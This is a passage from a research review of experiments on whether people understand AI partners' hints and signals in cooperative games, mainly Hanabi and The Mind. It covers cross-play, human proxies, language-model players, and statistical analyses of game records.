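| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The "all" row also includes two newcomers. The difference between the two AI agents is not statistically significant, and with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, their lead over the human experts is also uncertain. The results are clearer for the experts, who did very well with one another and poorly with beginners. The researchers suggest that experts do well together because they follow a few well-known sets of conventions. A human partner is therefore not necessarily easier to read than an AI, and a low score with an AI is hard to interpret without a human pair's score for comparison.

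In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two AI agents. This time they knew which agent they were playing with, and they earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 over 113 games and 21.21 with the simpler agent over 111. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097). The averages also combine early games with later ones, when the experts may have learned how each agent plays.

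### Proxies in place of people

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues replaced the human players with programs in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). They built four of these human proxies, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player, from more than 147,000 games on the site hanab.live.

They too began with behavioural cloning, but the clones failed in positions that rarely occur in human games. The three-player clones scored zero in about 70 per cent of games with copies of themselves. The researchers therefore trained the clones further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's choices, and the share of zero scores fell below 1 per cent. After this training, the two-player proxies still predicted 63 per cent of human moves in unseen games, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones.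 They also gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information about the cards they played.

Entrants to the challenge get 3,079 of the human games to learn from and one run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The proxies stay on the researchers' server so that nobody can train against them. In the first two-player results, level-4 Off-Belief Learning scored highest, with 21.04 points, and used none of the human games. An agent trained to play as well as possible with a clone of the players in those 3,079 games scored 19.41, and Other-Play scored 13.91. The proxies averaged 22.76 with each other.

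The result depends on which people a proxy imitates. The hanab.live players all followed a published set of conventions, and the released two-player games average 23.37 points, compared with 15.88 in the BoardGameArena training games. An agent that does well with the challenge's proxies suits practised players who share a system, but it may not suit the beginners in the piKL3 experiment. The Dizdarević team also writes that the ultimate validation of the proxies would be to have them play with people, which it leaves to future work.

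### Language models as players

Language models are trained on human writing, which may include Hanabi's rules and strategy guides. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested teams of two to five copies of the same model, and teams kept their points even if they lost all their lives. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally averaged more than 13 points, even with a minimal description of the game, while other models generally stayed below 10. With a fuller prompt that listed what each card could still be, the best models averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

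The researchers also had some models keep their own notes on what each player knew, as a person must. OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than with the fuller prompt, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower. A model that loses track of what its partner knows may repeat a hint for no reason, and the partner may then look for a meaning in it.

In this notes setting, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with its own copies, and o4-mini averaged 11.3 with its own. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, so cross-play did not produce the collapse seen in self-play agents. The evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of models. Models trained on similar text may share some ways of reading hints, or they may only be relying mostly on literal content, which needs no shared conventions.

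The models' habits also changed with the prompt. With the minimal prompt, o4-mini discarded only when the team had no hint tokens left, but it discarded more often with the fuller prompt. A person who had learned what o4-mini's discards meant under one prompt could misread them under the other.

The closest thing to a test with people is DeepSeek-R1's entry in Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge. In two-player games with the human proxies, it averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when its prompt also described the proxies' conventions. At least half the games scored zero with either prompt. In three-player games, it averaged more than 14 points with either prompt and beat every other entrant, but Off-Belief Learning did not take part. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each test instead of 1,000.

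### How well simulations predict play with people

Cross-play is good at catching private codes. It takes few resources, so Hu and colleagues could run 10,000 games for every pair of agents and then count how each agent responded to each hint. They consider a high cross-play score necessary for an agent to do well with unfamiliar people, but the scores of three agents that later played with people show that it is far from sufficient.

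| Agent | Simulated partner | Score with that partner | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | Agents that differed only in their random starting point | 20.99 | 9.15 |
| Other-Play agent | Separately trained Other-Play agents | 22.07 | 15.75 |
| Simpler agent in the piKL3 study | The clone it trained with | 23.19 | 16.73 |

The last row comes from different players and a stricter scoring rule, so its human score is not comparable with the other two. In the first two rows, the agents were about one point apart in simulation but more than six points apart with people. Agents trained by the same method can arrive at the same code, in which case cross-play shows no mismatch. Bard and colleagues had already found that separate training runs of a type of agent with almost no memory produced nearly identical strategies. In these strategies, a number hint typically meant that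 the partner's newest card was playable. A person new to these agents would still have to discover that rule.

Human proxies avoid this problem because they learn their conventions from games between people, but those games contain few of the strange hints that an AI might give. Hu and colleagues warn that an agent trained against a clone may exploit the clone's poorly defined reactions to unfamiliar moves, and that the resulting play may confuse real people or even make them quit. The proxies in the challenge take the whole history of a game into account, so an unexpected hint can change what they do next. But their accuracy on ordinary human games doesn't show whether such a hint would change a person's play in the same way.

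Even if a simulated partner predicted every move a person made, it would not show how that person interpreted the AI's hints, because people may keep a hinted card whether or not they saw a message in the hint. It also would not reproduce attitudes, such as the dislike that Siu and colleagues found among people who played Hanabi with a learned agent. To find out whether people detect a purpose in an AI's hints, researchers have to show people those hints and vary how the AI chooses them.

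## Experiments that change how the AI chooses its hints

Two experiments with Hanabi randomly assigned people to play with agents that chose their hints differently, while the rules of the game stayed the same. Eger and colleagues compared three agents in 2017, and Liang and colleagues compared two in 2019. All five are old programs that follow handwritten rules, so the results can't show how well current AI systems give hints. They do bear on how people interpret the hints they get.

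### Outer, Intentional and Full

The baseline agent, Outer, follows a 2015 design by Hirotaka Osawa. On each turn it takes the first of these steps that it can:

1. play a card that it knows is playable
2. discard a card that it knows is useless
3. give a hint
4. discard some other card

Outer works out its own cards by elimination. If a hint shows that it holds a 5 and it can see the 5s of four colours, its card must be the 5 of the fifth colour.

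*Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) describes Osawa's best agent as one that points out playable cards in other players' hands and tracks what those players already know. Agents of this family also give hints that have no immediate use and only add to the partner's knowledge. Outer gives random hints when it has nothing better.

Intentional keeps steps 1 and 2 and replaces the other two. After labelling the person's cards "play", "discard", "may discard" or "keep", it considers every colour and number it could hint and predicts how the person would react to each. It predicts that the person will play a hinted card if it could be playable, discard it if it could be one the pair can spare, and otherwise keep it. It predicts no action on cards that the hint doesn't point to.

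The Intentional agent rejects any hint that would lead the person to play a card without the "play" label, or to discard a card labelled "play" or "keep". The remaining hints earn 3 points for each correct play they would cause, 2 for each useless card discarded and 1 for each spare card discarded. The agent gives the hint with the highest total, or no hint if none scores above zero. Eger's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, match this procedure to all four of Grice's maxims. The rules of Hanabi guarantee that hints are true, and the agent avoids redundant hints, hints that serve no goal, and hints that could serve several.

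When Intentional discards, it picks the card whose loss it expects to cost the fewest points.

The third agent, Full, gives hints and discards cards as Intentional does, but also applies the prediction rule to the hints it receives. If a person points to a card that could be playable, Full plays it, whereas Intentional waits until it is certain the card is playable. Because Full and Intentional differ only in how they interpret the person's hints, the relevant comparison for how people interpret the AI is between Intentional and Outer.

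### One hand, two hints

Suppose a game has just begun and no cards are on the table. The person holds the blue 1 and the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the AI holds no red or blue cards. Only the blue 1 is playable.

At first, each of the person's five cards could be any of 25 kinds (five colours times five numbers), which makes 125 possibilities across the hand. The table shows how many remain after each hint and how Intentional's algorithm scores that hint.

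| Hint | Possibilities left | Predicted reaction | Intentional's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 40 | Plays red cards, none of them playable | Rejected |
| "Blue" | 85 | Plays the blue 1 | 3 |
| "1" | 85 | Plays the blue 1 | 3 |
| "2", "3" or "4" | 85 | Discards a spare red card | 1 |
| "5" | 85 | Keeps the red 5 | 0 |

An agent that tries to tell the person as much as possible says "red". It would reach the same choice by calculating entropy, a measure of uncertainty that also takes account of how likely each possibility is:

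H = −Σ p log₂ p

If we treat the cards separately and ignore what the person can see in the AI's hand, the hint "red" removes about 9.6 bits of uncertainty, and no other hint removes more than 3.6.

This is the misleading hint described earlier. Someone who expects hints to have an immediate use will play one of the red cards, and the pair will lose a life. If that card is the 5, the pair can no longer complete the red stack.

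Intentional gives the hint "blue". The same person reasons in the same way and correctly plays the blue card, although a play based only on the hint's literal content would usually fail. The hint "1" would have been safer, because every 1 is playable on an empty table. But the prediction rule requires only that a card *could* be playable, so both hints score 3 points. The published algorithm tries colours first and keeps the earlier hint in a tie, so it chooses "blue". Intentional can therefore give a hint that works only if the person reads a purpose into it, even when a plainer one is available.

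Outer might not say "red" with this hand, but when it falls back on a random hint, that hint may be just as misleading. The person cannot tell the random hints from the useful ones.

### Scores with copies and scores with people

Eger and colleagues first ran 10,000 simulated games for each pairing of their agents. Intentional averaged 12.6 points with a copy of itself, about the same as two copies of Outer, which averaged 12.8. Intentional gave hints that required an inference but did not make such inferences when it received hints. Intentional and Full together averaged 14.6, and two copies of Full averaged 17.1. Full and Outer together averaged only 6.9, partly because Full tried to infer a purpose from Outer's random hints.

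Intentional's way of hinting was beneficial when the agent played with people, but a test that paired each agent only with copies of itself would have shown no benefit.

Eger and colleagues recruited players through social media, the site BoardGameGeek and a board game forum on Reddit, and 224 of them finished at least one game. Each played in a web browser with one randomly chosen agent and one of five decks. They knew their partner was an AI, but not which agent it was or how it would behave. For their first game, 79 people had Outer, 73 had Intentional and 72 had Full. Most of the players (148) said they played board or card games very often, and only 14 said they were not gamers, so the results may not carry over to people who have never learned to look for a purpose in a hint.

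The paper plots the scores instead of listing averages, but it tests the differences. In first games, people scored higher with Intentional than with Outer (p < 0.0001), and the choice of agent still affected scores after the researchers controlled for the deck and the player's age and experience. Scores with Full varied more. Its most common scores were slightly higher than Intentional's, but many people scored much lower with it, and its lead over Outer was uncertain (p = 0.07). A likely reason is that Full acts on hints readily. If a person points to a card only to say what it is, Full may play it and lose a life.

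Since the agents were assigned at random, something about Intentional's program caused the higher scores. The hints may not explain the whole difference, because Intentional also discards differently from Outer, and throwing away fewer valuable cards would raise the score even if people took every hint literally. An experiment that gave both agents the same discard rule would show how much the hints contributed.

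After the first game, people could keep playing, with a newly shuffled deck and a randomly chosen agent each time, bringing the total to 1,211 games. Across all games, Full's lead over Outer became clear (p < 0.0001), and the difference between Full and Intentional was no longer significant. Scores with Full rose slightly as players gained experience, while scores with Outer fell. Eger and colleagues suggest that players came to expect purposeful hints and were then surprised when they were randomly paired with Outer.

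The explanation is plausible, but the later games are weaker evidence than the first ones. People chose whether to continue, and a few of them may have supplied much of the data. Fukushima and colleagues report that in a later, larger release of the game records, two participants made 53 per cent of human plays, while the median participant played two games.

### A good score without an intention

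Even if the hints caused the whole difference, the scores show only that people could use the hints, not that they attributed an intention to the agent.

Intentional predicts that its partner will play any hinted card that could be playable. A person can follow the same rule without thinking about why the partner gave the hint. Because Intentional rejects every hint that would make the rule fail, someone who follows the rule blindly will do well with Intentional but lose lives with Outer. Eger and colleagues found this pattern. Experienced players may have learned the habit in games with people.

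The same pattern would appear if players reasoned carefully about the agent's purpose, because the rule and the reasoning lead to the same move after most of Intentional's hints. A final score combines dozens of moves, so it cannot show which of the two players used. Data on individual plays can distinguish them better, and Fukushima and colleagues use such data in a 2026 reanalysis of these games.

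Eger and colleagues did ask players directly about intention, in a survey after the first game. Players rated how often the AI had performed goal-directed actions, on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". They also said how well the AI had played and how much they had enjoyed playing with it.

People who rated the AI as more goal-directed also tended to like it more (Kendall's τ = 0.45) and to think it more skilful (τ = 0.52). Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.45 means that in about 72 of every 100 pairs of respondents, the person who rated the AI as more goal-directed also liked it more. The researchers take these correlations as further evidence that players prefer agents that act intentionally.

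But the interface showed players their score before they answered. Players who had scored well could rate the AI as purposeful, skilful and pleasant for that reason alone, and the three ratings would then be correlated however players had interpreted the hints. The question also concerns the AI's play in general, so a person could answer "always" after misunderstanding half its hints.

The paper does not compare the goal-directedness ratings of Outer and Intentional, which would have been the most direct test of whether purposeful hints make an agent look purposeful. Its comparison of enjoyment is also weak. Among people who scored between 13 and 18 points, 10 of the 14 who played with Full gave it at least the middle rating, as did 7 of the 33 who played with Intentional (p = 0.08). Chris Martens, one of the researchers, made stronger claims in the NC State news article *Making AI 'Intentional'*,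 saying that players had found Full both more fun and more intentional than the other programs. The paper's tests do not establish either claim for players as a whole.

### The follow-up and the use of timing

In *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players* (2020), Eger and colleagues extended the agents and built two variants that interpret the person's actions differently. They ran two experiments, one on the intentional component and one on how the agent interprets the information it receives.

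The agent in the follow-up also measures how long the person thinks before acting and uses this to help interpret the move. According to Eger's slides, a longer wait typically means the person is less certain, and an online experiment showed that the timing information can help.

This result is about how the AI interprets the person. It gives no reason to think that a person could interpret an AI's pauses, since a program's delay may reflect only how long a calculation took, unless a designer has tied it to something worth knowing. Some newer work on language models has the same focus. For example, *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) examined whether language models can infer what a user intends. Such studies can improve the AI's side of the cooperation, but they don't show whether the person understands the AI.

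### When players take the AI for a person

Liang and colleagues (2019) instead asked people whether their partner was a human or an AI. They randomly paired each player with one of two agents. One chose hints for their implicatures. The other was an entropy-based baseline, from the same family as the agent that says "red" in the worked example. They collected 904 completed games and 246 completed surveys.

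Fukushima and colleagues report that 41 per cent of the people who played with the implicature agent thought their partner was human, compared with 24 per cent of those who played with the baseline. If the surveys were split about evenly between the two agents, this difference of 17 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. Still, most players in both groups did not think their partner was human.

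The paper's abstract describes the teams' performance as similar to that of other leading approaches. Because this compares the teams with agents from outside the study, it does not establish that the implicature agent's hints earned more points than the baseline's.

The surveys are also a selected sample, and there were far fewer of them than completed games. Some people may have played several times and answered once, but others probably left without answering. Random pairing makes the two groups of players comparable at the start, but they won't stay comparable if the agent affects who fills in the survey. Suppose that 24 per cent of all players would have judged either agent human, and that those people were twice as likely as the others to respond, but only with the implicature agent. The survey would then show 39 per cent for that agent and 24 per cent for the baseline, although the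 true rate was the same for both. Nothing indicates that selection was this strong, but the survey percentages cannot rule it out.

The larger problem is that people may judge whether a partner is human by its style, without detecting its intention. Hints like those that experienced players give may simply look familiar, even to someone who has not worked out what they are for. Blunders and uneven pauses may also seem human. To allow for the effect of pauses, the researchers who tested piKL3 made their agents wait longer over close decisions. A person could therefore notice no message in a hint and still answer "human".

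Conversely, a player may be sure that the partner is a program and understand all its hints, as people do with a satnav's instructions. The participants in Eger and colleagues' experiment all knew they were playing with an AI and still scored higher when it chose its hints by considering their likely reaction. Guesses about identity, including those people have since made about GPT-5 in the tangram game, measure what kind of partner people think they have. To learn what players think a particular hint is for, researchers have to look at what the players do with it or ask them.

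## Game records: whether people act on more than the literal message

A complete record of a Hanabi game includes the cards that the players could not see. For any card played, researchers can calculate how risky the play looked from the stated facts and check whether it succeeded. If a person's plays succeed far more often than expected from those facts, the person may have inferred more from the partner's choice of hints than the hints' literal content.

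Fukushima and colleagues made this comparison for 86,968 plays, including some from games with the AIs Outer, Intentional and Full. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Cordoba published the files from those games for the participants who agreed. Each file identifies the AI and contains enough detail to reconstruct the deck and every move. The files do not record what a person took a hint to mean, so researchers have to infer that from the cards the person played.

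### Calculating the literal risk

The literal failure probability is the chance that a card is a misplay, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards that the player can see. Fukushima and colleagues illustrate it with a card that earlier hints have narrowed to red or blue and to the numbers 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card will fit only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. The player subtracts the copies on the stacks, in the discard pile and in the partner's hand from those in the full deck. This leaves the following unseen copies:

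| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 (fits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 (fits) | 1 |

Eight unseen copies match the hints and three of them fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent.

Simple counting works here because the player has no information about the other cards in their hand. Usually they have some, and it matters. If hints prove that another card in the hand is the last unseen red 2, this card cannot be a red 2. The full calculation therefore considers every way of dealing the unseen cards that agrees with the hints:

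literal failure probability = (deals in which the card fails) ÷ (all deals that agree with the hints and the visible cards)

The convention gap compares this prediction with what happened:

convention gap = (average literal failure probability of the cards played) − (share of those cards that failed)

If someone played 100 cards like the one in the example and 30 failed, the gap would be 62.5 − 30 = 32.5 percentage points. A negative gap means the cards failed more often than the stated facts predict.

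### When the gap should be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over enough games, the gap approaches zero under three conditions:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal content they produce.
3. The player uses only the moves so far and the visible cards, with no help from outside the record, such as a chat message.

A partner can meet the second condition by picking one of the player's cards at random and tossing a coin to decide whether to name its colour or number. A partner who looks for playable cards to hint at does not meet it.

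The proof starts from all the shuffles that could have produced what the player has seen so far. If the shuffle was fair, these were all equally likely at the start. Under the second condition, the partner would have been equally likely to make the same choices with any of them, and under the third, so would the player. The shuffles are therefore still equally likely, and the share of them in which the card fails is the literal failure probability. In the long run, cards with a literal failure probability of 62.5 per cent will then fail 62.5 per cent of the time, however the player chooses which cards to play.

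The researchers disclose that AI assistants drafted the formal proof from their argument. They tested the result in simulation, using partners that met the second condition and six receivers that chose cards in very different ways. Over about 2.06 million plays, the gap was −0.01 points.

If the shuffle is fair and the player uses only the record, a lasting gap means the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. In the terms Lowe and colleagues introduced, this is evidence of positive signalling but does not establish positive listening. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because someone who plays only cards that are certain to fit will always have one, however much the partner's hints convey.

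### Human pairs, people with AI partners, and AI pairs

| Who played the card | Plays | Average literal failure probability | Failed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in human pairs | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI agents in AI pairs | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The AI pairs came from simulated games among seven rule-based agents. About 82 per cent of the cards they played were certain to fit, so those plays could not have produced a gap. The small negative figure comes from one agent, Flawed, which plays a card if it has at least a 25 per cent chance of fitting. Two other agents played many uncertain cards, which failed about as often as expected from the stated facts. The result reflects how these seven agents choose cards, and agents that learn by self-play can have much larger gaps.

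The human pairs came from hanab.live, the site whose games Dizdarević and colleagues used to build their human proxies. Fukushima and colleagues started with 1,500 recent games and had 425 games and 155 players left after removing unfinished games and the plays of known or suspected bots. The site's community shares a published system of conventions, whereas Board Game Arena warns that many players use different conventions and that a game goes badly when teammates interpret hints very differently. Fukushima and colleagues therefore expect the hanab.live gap to be near the upper end for human players.

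Even so, pairs of beginners on the site had a gap of 21.1 points, compared with 29.1 for pairs of experts. This comparison is weak evidence about skill because the researchers classified players by their average scores in these same games, and so partly sorted them by how often their plays succeeded.

People might also play differently with a partner they do not know. Bellemare, in *A Cooperative Benchmark* (2019), notes that people take fewer risks with a new group and may avoid finesses. On the literal measure, however, people took more risk with AI partners than human pairs did, an average of 39.1 per cent against 31.4. Most of the difference comes from 1,205 plays of cards that the stated facts showed were almost certain to fail. Without such plays, the averages would be about 34 and 31 per cent. The 1,205 plays also account for about a third of all failures by people with AI partners.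 The records do not show why people made them. Some may have overlooked a hint, and others may have given up on the game.

The human pairs and the people with AI partners used different sites and had different backgrounds, so the table cannot show that having an AI partner reduced the gap. Comparing the three AI agents within one experiment avoids that problem.

### The same people with different AI partners

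Judged by the literal messages alone, the risks people took were similar with all three agents, but their cards failed 14.4 per cent of the time with Full, 17.6 per cent with Intentional and 34.4 per cent with Outer. These failure rates were 24.1, 20.2 and 6.2 percentage points below the literal risk.

Differences between the people who played with each agent do not explain this. The server chose an agent at random for every game, so some participants played with more than one. Of the 69 people who played with both Full and Outer, 57 had a larger gap with Full. Of the 64 who played with both Intentional and Outer, 58 had a larger gap with Intentional. Among those who played at least three games with each agent in the pair, the gap was larger with Full for 22 of 22 people and with Intentional for 20 of 21. Participants chose when to stop playing, so partner order and practice effects were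 not balanced as they would be in a planned comparison.

Two participants made 53 per cent of the human plays, but they do not explain the difference either. When the researchers weighted all participants equally, the gaps were 19.4 points with Full, 19.7 with Intentional and 4.9 with Outer. This removes Full's lead over Intentional, and the researchers do not rank those two.

Outer's partners may have done worse because its pointing to a card was a poorer sign that the card could be played. Of the cards that Outer pointed to, 43.5 per cent were playable at the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for Full and 59.3 per cent for Intentional. But Outer's hints gave people at least as much literal information by one measure, ruling out 39.0 per cent of the possible identities of the cards in their hands, against about 36 per cent for the other two.

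People seem to have responded similarly to hints from all three agents. They played a card immediately after 57 per cent of Full's hints, 56 per cent of Intentional's and 60 per cent of Outer's. These plays failed 7.6, 8.3 and 30.8 per cent of the time, respectively. A player who recognised that Outer's hints were less reliable should have become more reluctant to play after them. However, players did not know which agent they had, and it could take several hints to find out. The similar response rates might therefore reflect a habit of playing hinted cards, but they could also come from thoughtful players who had not yet identified their partner.

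### Comparing the chosen card with the safest card

The gap measures how well the chosen cards did, but not whether the player chose them well. To examine the choice, Fukushima and colleagues calculated the literal failure probability of every card in a person's hand on each turn when that person played a card. They then determined what would have happened if the person had played the card with the lowest probability, the literally safest card. They made the same comparison with the card the partner had hinted at most recently.

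| Partner | Card the person played: failed | Literally safest card: would have failed | Most recently hinted card: would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 14.4% | 22.5% | 17.2% |
| Intentional | 17.6% | 23.0% | 19.8% |
| Outer | 34.4% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Another person | 5.3% | 15.6% | 26.7% |

With Full and Intentional, people often played a card that looked riskier than the literally safest one, and they failed less often as a result. The cards they played with Full had an average literal failure probability of 38.5 per cent, compared with 32.0 per cent for the safest cards. Someone relying only on the stated facts would have no reason to expect the riskier cards to do better. Of the game-record results, this comes closest to showing that people read a purpose into the hints.

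With Outer, people accepted about seven extra points of literal risk but failed only 1.4 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. They departed from the stated facts about as much as they did with the other agents, but gained little or nothing from it.

The last column shows how often plays would have failed if people had always played the most recently hinted card. With Full, the failure rate would have been 17.2 per cent, which is better than playing the safest card and only slightly worse than what people did. A person could therefore get much of the benefit without considering what Full was trying to achieve. But one hint often points to several cards, so the player also needs a good way of choosing among them. The figures in the table assume that the player picks the newest. Picking the oldest would have failed 24.1 per cent of the time with Full, no better than playing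 the safest card.

People tended to follow recent hints. When they played a card with an AI partner one or two turns after a hint, they chose the most recently hinted card, or the newest of these if several tied, 92 per cent of the time. In a statistical model of which card a person would choose from their hand, the odds of choosing a card fell by about a third for each turn since its last hint, with literal risk and several other features of the cards held constant. Recency may matter because people see a fresh hint as an instruction, or because a recent hint draws their attention to the card.

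If human pairs had always played the most recently hinted card, they would have failed 26.7 per cent of the time, five times as often as they did. They must have had a better way to tell which hinted cards to play now and which to keep, or when to play a card that no hint had pointed to.

Each of these comparisons changes only one turn. A player who always followed one of these rules would reach different positions and receive different hints, so the table does not predict how well they would do over a whole game.

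### Cards that no hint had pointed to

People with AI partners played 778 cards that no hint had pointed to, and 84.3 per cent of them failed, compared with the 72.2 per cent expected from the stated facts. Human pairs played 484 such cards, and 22.3 per cent failed, compared with an expected 68.5 per cent.

Fukushima and colleagues suggest that the AI partners' silence about a card was itself informative. If a partner points to playable cards first, a card that it has not mentioned is less likely to be playable than the stated facts imply. Suppose that a card fits with probability 0.3, and that the partner leaves 40 per cent of playable cards unmentioned but 80 per cent of unplayable ones. These percentages are invented for illustration. The chance that an unmentioned card fits is then:

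(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.18

Based on the literal message alone, the card has a 70 per cent chance of failing, but the actual chance is about 82 per cent. A person who plays it may have missed what the partner's silence implied, or may have understood and played the card anyway for lack of a better option.

The explanation fits the results for the Intentional and Outer agents, where unmentioned cards failed 14 and 16 points more often than predicted. For the Full agent, the difference was only 5 points and could be chance. Nobody has tested the explanation directly by changing which cards an agent leaves unmentioned.

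Human pairs probably did better because a hint about one card can carry a message about another. Hints about other cards had ruled out at least one colour or number for about 78 per cent of the unmentioned cards they played. These cards failed 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 48.6 per cent for the rest. The literal calculation already includes what such hints rule out, so this information alone does not explain the low failure rate. Written convention systems do include indirect messages. In *Turbo v2*, a system for two-player Hanabi, one kind of hint also protects a different card from being discarded. The game records do not show which conventions each pair used, so the source of the extra information remains uncertain.

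### Learned agents and language models

Off-Belief Learning agents offer a useful check because each level reads more into past moves than the one below it. Their gap rises from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5 because the higher-level agents play cards that look riskier but fail less often. Across these levels, the average literal failure probability rises from 7.8 to 24.1 per cent, while the failure rate falls from 6.3 to 2.4 per cent.

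The self-play results rest on one trained agent at each level, and no theorem guarantees this steady increase. But the results make it more credible that the gap grows when partners use hints to convey more than the hints literally say. They also show that trained agents, like people, can produce a large gap.

However, a total near zero can hide important differences between cards. When a level-1 agent moved first with a level-5 partner, its overall gap was 0.1 points. But cards that no hint had pointed to failed 19.5 points more often than predicted, while cards with one hint failed 2.5 points less often. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the total alone doesn't show that the level-1 agent was choosing badly among unmentioned cards.

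Fukushima and colleagues also paired a new version of Full with language models, including GPT-5.4, in five sets of 50 games. Full's gap ranged from 11.8 to 37.8 points, so the language models' choice of hints carried information beyond the literal content, at least for a partner that acts on hints as readily as Full does. Full's hints rarely had a chance to affect what GPT-5.4 played, because on 96 per cent of its plays it chose a card that was certain to fit.

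The smaller GPT-5.4-mini, answering without step-by-step reasoning, took more risks. It played 56 uncertain cards, and 76.8 per cent of them failed, close to the 71.9 per cent expected from the stated facts. These games stopped after 30 rounds, usually with cards left in the deck. Each model also kept notes from one game to the next, so each set of 50 games is closer to one long trial than to 50 separate ones. No people took part, so the results do not show whether a person could use a language model's hints.

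### Why a large gap does not prove understanding

A program that takes no account of its partner's purpose can still have a large gap. In one simulation, the receiver followed a fixed rule of playing the newest card a hint pointed to. With a partner called IGGI, which hints at playable cards, the receiver's cards failed 31.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 46.7 per cent predicted from the stated facts, a gap of 15.5 points. With the same rule and a version of Outer as the partner, the gap was 1.2 points. Differences between the partners could therefore also explain people's larger gaps with Full and Intentional.

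A larger gap does not mean better play either. When Full played cards in response to people's hints, the gap was 16.9 points and 15.4 per cent of the cards failed. Intentional and Outer almost never played an uncertain card, so their gaps were about zero and their cards hardly ever failed. Under the official rule that a third misplay reduces the score to zero, people averaged 12.1 points with Intentional and 7.2 with Full. A third misplay ended 61 per cent of the games with Full and 26 per cent of those with Intentional.

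Information from outside the record could also produce a gap. The hanab.live players may have chatted or inferred something from how long a partner hesitated, and the researchers cannot rule this out. A person who reads a partner's hesitation correctly is still interpreting the partner, but the gap would then overstate how much information came from the choice of hint.

Fukushima and colleagues cannot tell whether people read the hints as instructions, followed a fixed rule that happened to suit the partner, or adjusted to the partner's habits by observing results. The researchers propose partner-swap experiments to separate these explanations. In one possible version, people would first play with an AI that points to cards they should play, then with one that uses similar hints for cards they should keep. The researchers would tell half of them how the new partner chooses its hints.

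People who follow a fixed rule would keep playing the hinted cards even after being told that the partner's purpose is different. Those who learn only from results would change how they play after some of the cards failed. Those who reason about the partner's purpose should change at the first suitable hint, as long as they know that the purpose is different.

In Eger and colleagues' games, 106 people changed partners, each playing with at least two of the agents. But nobody told the players which agent they had, so even someone who reasoned carefully about each hint would have had no reason to respond differently at first. It is also unclear from the records whether people adjusted later, because only ten people had played ten or more games with any one agent, and the statistical model that Fukushima and colleagues fitted to their games did not meet the researchers' own standard for a reliable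 estimate.

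## Repeated play: whether people learn an AI partner's signals

The Hanabi records show little about learning because few people played many games with the same agent. Two experiments from 2026 paired each person with one partner for a whole series of turns. In The Mind, people made fewer errors as they got used to partners whose only signal was how long they waited. In the tangram game, people and GPT-5 also improved, but they still misunderstood roughly three in ten descriptions by the end.

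### Two rules for waiting

Yang and colleagues recruited 150 people to play The Mind with one of five programs, 30 people per program. A full game used 110 cards, 55 for each player.

The linear program waits in proportion to the gap between its lowest card and the last card played:

waiting time = τ × (its lowest card − the last card played)

The tempo, τ, started at 0.5 seconds per number. At that tempo, if the last card was an 80 and the program's lowest card is a 90, the program waits 5 seconds. A person who has learned the tempo can use this silence to narrow down the program's lowest card, which must be above 85 after three seconds. But the linear program doesn't use the person's silence to infer anything about their cards.

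The Bayesian program uses the person's silence as evidence about their hand. If c is the last card played and t is the time since then, it calculates

P(person's lowest card is k | silence until t) ∝ exp(−(t / (τ × (k − c)))²) × P(k)

P(k) is the probability, before any waiting, that the person's lowest card is k, based on the cards the program can't see. The other factor is the chance that someone holding k would still be waiting, which falls fastest for cards just above c because the person would probably have played one of those already. The program adds up the probabilities of all the cards above its own and plays once the total reaches 85 per cent.

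Suppose the last card played was an 80, each player has one card left, and the program holds a 90. The person could hold any of nine lower cards or ten higher ones.

| Seconds of silence | Probability that the program holds the lower card |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% |
| 1 | 60.7% |
| 2 | 69.7% |
| 3 | 77.8% |
| 4 | 84.6% |
| 5 | 90.0% |

The program plays just after four seconds, about a second before the linear program would. With an 82, it would play at once, because only the 81 could be lower, so the probability that it holds the lowest card starts at 94.7 per cent. If the person held five cards instead of one, the program with the 90 would start at about 2 per cent and wait longer. So a person can't convert this program's pauses into card numbers at one fixed rate.

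Both programs also came in a calibrating version, which adjusts its tempo after each card:

new tempo = 0.7 × old tempo + 0.3 × (seconds waited ÷ gap between the cards)

If a person takes eight seconds to play a card ten above the last one, the tempo slows from 0.5 to 0.59 seconds per number. The fifth program ignored the cards and played or waited with equal probability every second.

### Fewer errors with practice

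For the calibrating programs, Yang and colleagues compared the first and last thirds of each player's cards. They attributed each error to whoever played too early. OpenAI's GPT-6 played the same deals.

| Player | Calibrating partner | Errors in first third | Errors in last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Linear | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| People | Bayesian | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 | Linear | 9.5% | 9.4% |
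| GPT-6 | Bayesian | 10.0% | 7.2% |

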